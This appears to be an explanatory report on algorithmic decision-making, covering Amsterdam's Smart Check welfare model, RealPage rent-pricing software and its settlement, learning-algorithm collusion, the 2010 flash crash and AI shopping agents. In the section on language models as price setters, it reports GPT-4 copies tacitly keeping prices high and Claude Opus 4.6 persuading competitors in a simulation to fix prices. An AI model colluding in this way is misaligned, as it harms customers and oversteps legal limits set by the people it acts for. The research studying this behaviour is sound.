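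The reweighting may have overcorrected. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets and found that reweighting lowers the scores of the group with more recorded problems and raises those of the other group. With a decision tree model, reweighting turned a 0.3-percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of missed cases into a 4.3-point difference in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the larger gap.

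Amsterdam calculated its weights from people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If nationality groups differed less among ordinary applicants, the correction would have been too strong for those applicants. This would not directly explain why the gender bias also reversed, because the city made no correction for gender. Reweighting could have affected the gender bias indirectly, through features related to both nationality and gender, but the tests showed little sign of this.

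Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22 percent more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in six. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, chance would be a poor explanation, because an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 200.

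The pilot showed the same pattern that the city had found among its caseworkers. The labels might explain this, because a false positive is a flagged case in which an investigator finds nothing, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. If investigators were quicker to see problems in applications from men and foreigners, women and Dutch applicants would appear to be wrongly flagged more often, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. But the same habits should then have affected the earlier test of the first model, which showed the opposite pattern. The applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021.

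Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. More data would have helped rule out chance. To check the labels, the city would also have needed two investigators to judge the same applications independently, without knowing the applicants' nationality or gender.

### Can officials correct the algorithm?

Smart Check flagged applications for possible investigation, but employees decided every case. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also planned training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

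Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to correct the algorithms as the policies expect, and their presence makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

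Experiments partly support this criticism, though officials do not always follow an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that in one laboratory study people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Some judges outperform the algorithm, but a study of sentencing found that a defendant's race, age and job predicted when judges would depart from its advice. Letting officials overrule a model can therefore bring back the bias that the model was supposed to remove.

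The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

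Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not just investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them effort in reviewing a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test an algorithm-only group directly.

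The result is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to provide, so it does not contradict him. But the social workers worked under different conditions from Amsterdam's reviewers. They discussed every report and had information that the algorithm lacked, while Smart Check's first reviewers mainly saw applications that the model had flagged as suspicious. If only 15 percent of flags are correct, a reviewer has to reject 85 of every 100. The rise in investigations suggests that the reviewers rejected too few. Other staff could still refer an application that the model had not flagged, but they had less reason to look for problems in it.

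According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, see how confident it is, and suffer no career penalty for disagreeing. Reviewers under pressure to process many cases tend to approve whatever the system proposes. An agency could test for this by adding some applications with deliberately wrong flags and counting how many of those flags its staff reject.

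### The pilot and the register as oversight

The pilot protected applicants because the city measured bias before and during live use and was willing to stop. Preventing unintended discrimination was a condition for continuing, so de Koning's team could not treat the result as a minor defect. The city also let journalists check the system, which was unusual. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent the city their code. Officials ran it on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

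A better design would have found some problems earlier. The city could have first run Smart Check on all incoming applications for several months without acting on the results, to learn how many it would flag. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications would have shown the true base rate, though it would have bothered some people without cause. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers, much as hospitals have done with sepsis alerts, would have shown whether the model was better.

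Democratic control came late, as council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development. The Participation Council had been involved since 2021, but it could only advise. Surveys suggest that officials should not treat general public opinion as a substitute for consultation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes research with over 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than other people, who overestimated the recipients' trust. Offering a right of appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

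Public registers are a weaker safeguard than pilots. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but contains none of the pilot's results. It still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing which applications to investigate. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the entry for Avola, another tool for caseworkers, and calls its assurance that a human has the final say "comforting but shaky". Registers would be more useful if agencies had to publish error rates from live use and their reasons for no longer using a tool.

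Other Dutch audits suggest that Amsterdam was more thorough than most. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its standards. An audit of Utrecht, summarised in Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), found that staff mostly failed to follow up and monitor the risks of algorithms and that the city council received only general information.

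Stopping Smart Check also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, says that a second person checks every decision on an application, that staff can take training on prejudice, and that the department does not ask about or record applicants' origin. Not recording origin makes deliberate discrimination by caseworkers harder, but it also makes it harder for the city to check whether they treat people equally.

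## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms that learn

Amsterdam could test Smart Check in isolation, but the effect of pricing software also depends on the software competitors use. Competing firms may all take advice from one program that uses their private data, or each firm may use its own program, and the programs may learn to keep prices high without communicating. Shared advice is the subject of a long series of American lawsuits over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. Most of the evidence on learned coordination comes from simulations.

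### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage's main pricing programs were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). According to the complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), landlords used them to price about 3 million apartments. The landlords gave RealPage private details of each lease, such as the rent after discounts. RealPage collected similar data through its other products, which covered more than 16 million units.

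RealPage trained AIRM's models of supply and demand on millions of leases from across the country. Every night, AIRM used these models to forecast each building's vacancies and applications and recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, AIRM recommended changing the rent. It used private data from similar buildings to estimate how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each rent.

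After a manager entered a rent for a floor plan, AIRM calculated prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. This step could also use competitors' data, so those data could affect the final rent even if the manager had rejected AIRM's recommendation.

The software calculated a range from the rents of competing buildings. It would recommend a rent above the top of the range, but never one below the bottom. For example, if the range was $1,800 to $2,200 and a building's own demand justified $2,300, the software could recommend $2,300. If demand justified only $1,700, it recommended $1,800.

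The software also recommended an increase when competitors' rents rose, even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance. If neighbouring landlords used the software too, that increase entered the data used for their next recommendations, creating a feedback loop.

### How often landlords followed the recommendations

A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to give a business reason for each one she did not accept. A RealPage pricing adviser who disagreed with her reason took the matter to her regional manager. The software could also accept recommendations automatically, by default for changes of up to 3 percent a day or 8 percent a week.

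From 2017 to mid-2023, landlords set 40 to 50 percent of new-lease rents within 1 percent of RealPage's recommendation, nearly 60 percent within 2.5 percent, and more than 85 percent within 5 percent. The Justice Department treats the 2.5 and 5 percent figures as evidence of influence, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A competent manager might often come within 5 percent without the software, since that is a $100 margin on a $2,000 apartment. The rules for rejecting recommendations are clearer evidence that RealPage tried to influence rents.

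### The allegations and RealPage's defence

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share private data and align their pricing. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. RealPage itself estimated that it controlled at least 80 percent of that market.

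The complaint quotes a RealPage vice president who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry down. A landlord wrote that another RealPage product's use of subscribers' data was "classic price fixing". Prosecutors chose the most damaging remarks they could find, and RealPage settled before those remarks could be tested at trial.

RealPage denies any wrongdoing. Its lawyer argued that the company's use of private data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. This is possible in principle, because a landlord with better forecasts can cut rents sooner when demand falls.

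Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied American buildings from 2005 to 2019. Pricing software made rents more responsive to the market, as landlords who used it charged less than others in downturns and more in recoveries. But the study also found some evidence of coordination, because a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit fitted the data better than one in which they competed. The estimated cost of coordination was $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

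That estimate is uncertain. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put the figure at $53 and warned that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion". Their test shows which of two models fits better, but both could be wrong. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated $70 a month and a total of $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

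An article in PYMNTS gives a reason why the effect might be small. When most apartments are occupied, competitors have few vacancies, so a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to them. Coordination then adds little to what each landlord could charge alone.

Pooling data can also change rents without coordination, because each landlord knows more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, but their work is still preliminary. The distinction matters for the remedy, because limits on data would address harm from shared information but might not be enough if landlords coordinate by following the same pricing rules.

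### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms.

| Part of the software | What the complaint described | What the settlement requires |
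|---|---|---|
| Nightly recommendations | Used competitors' current private data | No private data from other owners, with narrow exceptions |
| Training | Used private data from competing landlords | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local patterns | Nightly estimates used data from nearby buildings | Existing models may distinguish states but no smaller areas, and new models may not distinguish regions at all |
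| Price range | Rents could go above the range but not below it | Landlords must be able to let rents go as far below the range as above it |
| Automatic acceptance | Came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Rejected recommendations | Needed a reason and could go to a superior | RealPage may not discourage rejection |

The settlement lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. An independent monitor checks compliance for at least the first three years, and the government may inspect the software's code. The government therefore has far better access to this software than outside researchers have had to TikTok's feed or ChatGPT.

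The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) leaves a gap by treating information that a landlord types in about a competitor separately from the data RealPage collects. RealPage may not train its models on the typed-in information or show it to other landlords, but the ban on using other owners' data in nightly recommendations does not cover it. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked why the department would allow such use and how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The department stood by the settlement in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

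A later settlement with one of the landlords, Pinnacle, is stricter. Its terms, proposed in September 2026 and explained in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), would bar Pinnacle from using outside pricing software that pools data from different owners or was trained on any other company's data. RealPage could therefore comply with its own settlement and still have a product that Pinnacle may not use.

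In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is less than four months of the harm implied by Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate, although their estimate also covers companies and tenants outside the lawsuit. Five attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whom the settlements cover (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In the federal case, several states say the Justice Department's agreement does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

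### State and city laws

McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law does not adequately address such schemes, and that new laws should target the features that make them harmful without burdening the rest. Legislators have made this distinction in different ways. In 2024, San Francisco became the first American city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed similar bans.

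In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents, even if the data are public. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's prices. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban on rent-setting algorithms in 2025.

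A ban only on using private data in rent-setting software would still let landlords use software that tracks advertised rents, which can help them compete. But it would not stop pricing programs from learning to coordinate by tracking one another's public prices.

### How separate programs can learn to keep prices high

In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not exchange messages, and their only instruction was to maximise their own firm's profit.

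In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm's share of potential customers depends on both prices:

share of firm 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. If the firms compete and consider only the current round, each charges about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

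The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last round's prices and the price it might charge now. The entry estimates how much profit that choice will eventually bring. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

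The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profits. The programs often try random prices at first, then do so less and less as they learn.

In the main example, the programs ended up earning about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with competing firms. With four firms, the figure was still 56 percent.

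High prices alone do not prove coordination, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to roughly their earlier prices over several rounds. The response made the first cut unprofitable in nearly all cases.

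To see why, suppose both firms in this market charge 1.80 and firm A cuts its price to 1.60. The reaction below is invented, and profits are per 10,000 potential customers.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 3,634 | 3,266 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2,725 | 3,266 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 3,042 | 3,266 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3,266 | 3,266 |

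If Firm A cuts its price, it gains 368 in the first round but loses 765 over the next two because Firm B lowers its price in response. If B never reacted, A would gain 368 every round. Customers would benefit from both lower prices, but the threat of B's reaction stops A from cutting.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

The programs learned very slowly. In the main example they needed about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the training may not carry over. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that coordination broke down when trained programs met rivals they had not trained with. Coordination survived when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn, which made them less dependent on one rival's behavior. Competitors that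 buy similar software from one supplier might therefore be more likely to coordinate.

The result also depends on the learning method. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. Prices rose well above the competitive level with the first kind of program but stayed close to it with the second. This is a strong reason not to treat Calvano and colleagues' result as a forecast for every market. It also means that an engineer can affect competition through a technical choice that seems unrelated to it.

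The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Margins rose by about 9 percent on average after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did, which is a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

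The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to avoid price wars. But the researchers could not see the software, and station managers may have learned over that year that price cuts were no longer profitable. Stations may also have adopted the software when margins were about to rise anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a head office's decision depends less on conditions at one station. The pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

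### Language models as price setters

A language model does not need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The copies had no instructions to coordinate. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn.

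The researchers told the models to seek high long-run profit, using two versions of the instructions. One included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, and were higher with the warning. The models given the warning also expressed more concern about price wars in their notes. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

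Later work suggests that this coordination is fragile when firms differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical open models charged 22 percent more than the competitive price in experiments. The excess fell to 10 percent when one model was less patient than the other and to 7 percent when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the coordination, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one then led and the other followed. Real firms differ in many ways, so experiments with identical models probably exaggerate the risk. But many firms may buy the same few models, which would make them more alike.

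Newer models have also fixed prices openly when they could write to each other. In February 2026, Andon Labs described a simulated contest between vending machine businesses in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices. An investigator could find this ordinary price fixing by reading the messages, but Fish and colleagues' models left no such messages.

### Why testing one program is not enough

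An auditor who examined one of Calvano and colleagues' programs before use would find no instruction to coordinate. If the auditor let it learn against a rival that always charged 1.80, the most profitable reply would be about 1.62, so a program that learned well would undercut the rival and appear competitive. The program can discover that undercutting leads to retaliation only when the rival also learns. High prices therefore emerge from the two programs learning together. The German study shows the same pattern, since a trial at one of two competing stations would have shown no change in margins.

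Auditors could test programs together and force a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. They would need the programs that competitors actually use, and the results might change after an update. The test can also miss some harm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without any retaliation when one firm uses a standard learning algorithm and another sets its prices to exploit how that algorithm learns, even though each firm has a legitimate reason for its choice.

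### Comparing the remedies

Competition law is better suited to the RealPage case than to algorithms that learn to coordinate. American law prohibits agreements to restrain competition, and contracts with a shared adviser may count as agreements. If each firm independently uses a program that learns to avoid price wars, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even if customers pay as much as they would under one.

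| Remedy | Effect on a shared adviser | Effect on separate learners | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on shared data | Keep competitors' private data out of recommendations | Little, because the programs can learn from public prices | Firms may still follow the same pricing rules |
| Rules on algorithm design | Can remove a bias towards increases and make advice easier to reject | Can restrict how programs learn or react to competitors | May also stop a program from matching a competitor's price cut |
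| Tests of market outcomes | Compare rents and vacancies in areas with more and fewer users | Compare margins before and after competing firms adopt software | Find harm only after customers have paid |

Limits on the data a program can use are the easiest to enforce, since a monitor can check what it receives. They are a sensible first step for rent-setting, where the software used information that a competitor could not normally obtain. Design rules can go further, as the settlement's rule on price ranges does, but a general rule for learning programs would be hard to write. For example, a ban on reacting to competitors' prices would prevent retaliation, but it would also prevent much ordinary competition.

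Of the three, only tests of market outcomes can detect harm without knowledge of how the software works. Such a study is possible in Germany because petrol stations there must report every price change to the competition authority. Authorities elsewhere could require firms in concentrated markets to report their prices, which pricing software they use and when they adopted it. If margins rose only after all the local competitors had adopted such software, the authority would know which programs to test together, though the rise would not prove an offence, since costs or demand may have changed too.

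## The 2010 flash crash and AI agents in shared markets

Automated traders can disrupt a market within minutes, whereas German petrol stations took about a year to raise their margins after adopting pricing software. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered almost as quickly. Stock exchanges have since adopted stronger automatic trading halts. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or posting for their users, now react to one another too, mostly in places without such halts.

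### What happened on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares and was then worth a little over $50,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the main findings of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owns |
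| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, buy E-minis and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini's price steadies and then rises |
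| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, bought many of the contracts at first. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, or 8 percent of the fund company's order. The high-frequency firms soon began passing contracts to one another. According to the regulators' report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds just before the halt, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

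In the stock market, many small investors had standing orders to sell if a price fell to a certain level. The crash triggered these orders when hardly any buyers were left. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining bids were stub quotes. Misunderstood Finance (2010), quoting the regulators, describes these as prices that market makers post to fulfil a duty to quote continuously. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

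### How an order can speed itself up

The fund company's program was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Such a rule is meant to keep a seller from overwhelming a quiet market. But the volume includes the program's own sales and any trades they set off, so its selling can cause it to sell faster.

Suppose that other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to k further trades as fast traders pass it on. Then

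sales next minute = 0.09 × (20,000 + (1 + k) × sales this minute)

| Further trades per contract sold (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Later minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | stay at about 1,978 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,580 | approach 3,913 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,906 | 6,370 | 9,253 | grow without limit |

The sales settle if 0.09 × (1 + k) is below 1, so k must be below about 10. This product plays the same role as the feedback strength in the watch-time example. The underlying mistake was to use volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. When fast traders pass the same contracts around, volume rises even though nobody new wants to own them.

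The feedback loop was probably weaker in practice than the rule implies. Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticises high-frequency trading, calculates from the regulators' figures that about 424,000 contracts changed hands between 2:41 and 2:44. At its 9% target, the program would have sold about 38,000 contracts in that time, which is more than it sold in the 13 minutes before the halt. The program therefore fell behind its target when trading was busiest.

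### Competing accounts of the cause

The regulators' account begins with Waddell & Reed's large order, but the company had a reasonable defence. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day, though the daily total is a poor comparison for an order that took about 20 minutes. The timing also counts against blaming the order alone. The program finished selling at 2:51, so it must have sold about 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the halt, more than twice as fast as before. The price was recovering during those minutes, so the order did much less damage once buyers had returned.

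Themis Trading blames the fast traders, whose trades with one another raised the volume and so sped up the selling program. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. The fast traders could still be at fault, because behaviour that is harmless on a calm day can be harmful when a huge order arrives. But a regulator who had tested one of their programs earlier that week would have seen nothing unusual, since the crash emerged from the interaction between traders.

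Kirilenko and colleagues recount other studies that emphasise different parts of the market. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found signs of trouble in the flow of orders hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between E-minis and the fund that tracks the same share index may have broken down, which would have left E-mini sellers without the buyers that arbitrageurs normally bring. They also found that half of the program's orders sold at whatever price was available, contrary to the data company Nanex's claim that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers.

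In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. His large sell orders may have made the market look weaker on the afternoon of the crash, but he had spoofed on many other days without a crash.

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". This seems right. Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous and buyers scarce, and probably neither the order nor the fast traders would have caused such a fall in a calmer market.

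### Automatic halts and price bands

The five-second halt came from a rule of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where E-minis trade. The exchange's software checks whether a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. If so, it stops all trades but still lets people place, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction, as it does every morning. The regulators concluded that a halt gives traders time to reconsider and to reset their programs.

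Halting the E-mini did not protect shares, which trade on many exchanges. The SEC and the exchanges therefore soon began testing pauses in individual shares across all US markets. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. One mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so price bands began replacing this rule in 2013. For most large companies, exchanges may not execute trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the past five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

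A separate rule halts trading across the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent.

These rules have a mixed record. The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, and each time the market reopened without a repeat of 2010. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen otherwise. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. The pauses made it hard to value funds, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. China did worse in January 2016 with a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes at a fall of 5 percent and for the day at 7 percent. After the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell before the second, and China dropped the rule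 within a week.

A halt therefore has to cover every venue where people can trade the same thing. It also needs a trigger that everyone accepts in advance, such as a percentage fall in price, with thresholds far enough apart that traders do not rush to trade before the next one is reached. Somebody must also have the authority to stop other people's trades. Exchanges meet all three requirements because they run the market and regulators can make them act together.

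### The Bank of England on AI in trading

Financial firms still give AI little control over trades. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which 80 percent of firms used AI agents but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

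The Bank has nevertheless become more worried. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its assessment that month, the committee raised a similar concern about agents at different institutions reacting to the same information (summarised in Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

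Similar reactions are dangerous because they can lead many firms to sell at once. Suppose 20 firms each sell 1,000 E-mini contracts during a day, and intermediaries are willing to hold 6,000. The intermediaries can handle each sale if the firms sell at different times. But if all 20 firms use the same model and it reacts to a headline, they try to sell 20,000 contracts at once, more than the intermediaries will hold.

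Firms share suppliers. In the Bank's survey, outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the reported cloud and computing arrangements. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. The survey does not show that the systems would trade alike, but most firms would find it hard to check whether they would.

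A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happens. The Bank disagreed, saying it was running scenarios and simulations with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In a June 2026 speech quoted in Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the simulations are meant to show which features of an agent's design cause herding. They can also test whether to build public goals into agents, or to add "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a market. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. The 2010 crash supports her view, since a person approving each trade could not have kept up with thousands of contracts a second.

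### AI buyers and sellers in a simulated marketplace

Financial regulators have given shopping agents less attention, but researchers have begun to test them in groups. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants bought things for customers and other agents sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wanted certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music, for example, the assistant searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents, received priced offers and paid for one.

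The researchers scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. The value was twice the average price of the requested items if the purchase met every requirement, and zero otherwise. If the dishes cost $20 on average, paying $18 at a suitable restaurant scores 40 − 18 = 22, but paying $18 at one without the required live music scores −18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the assistants were given the three best matches. The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still did better than a simple rule of buying the right dishes at the lowest price without checking for extras such as live music.

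When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total score fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its score probably understates what it can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The assistants also tended to take the first offer, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Taking the first of several equally good offers does an assistant no harm, so the bias matters only if assistants also ignore better offers that come later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that they do and that this partly explains the harm from longer lists. If so, businesses would gain more by answering quickly than by improving their food or prices, much as fast traders profit by reacting before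 slower ones. A marketplace could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together, as the exchange's auction did with orders after the 2010 halt.

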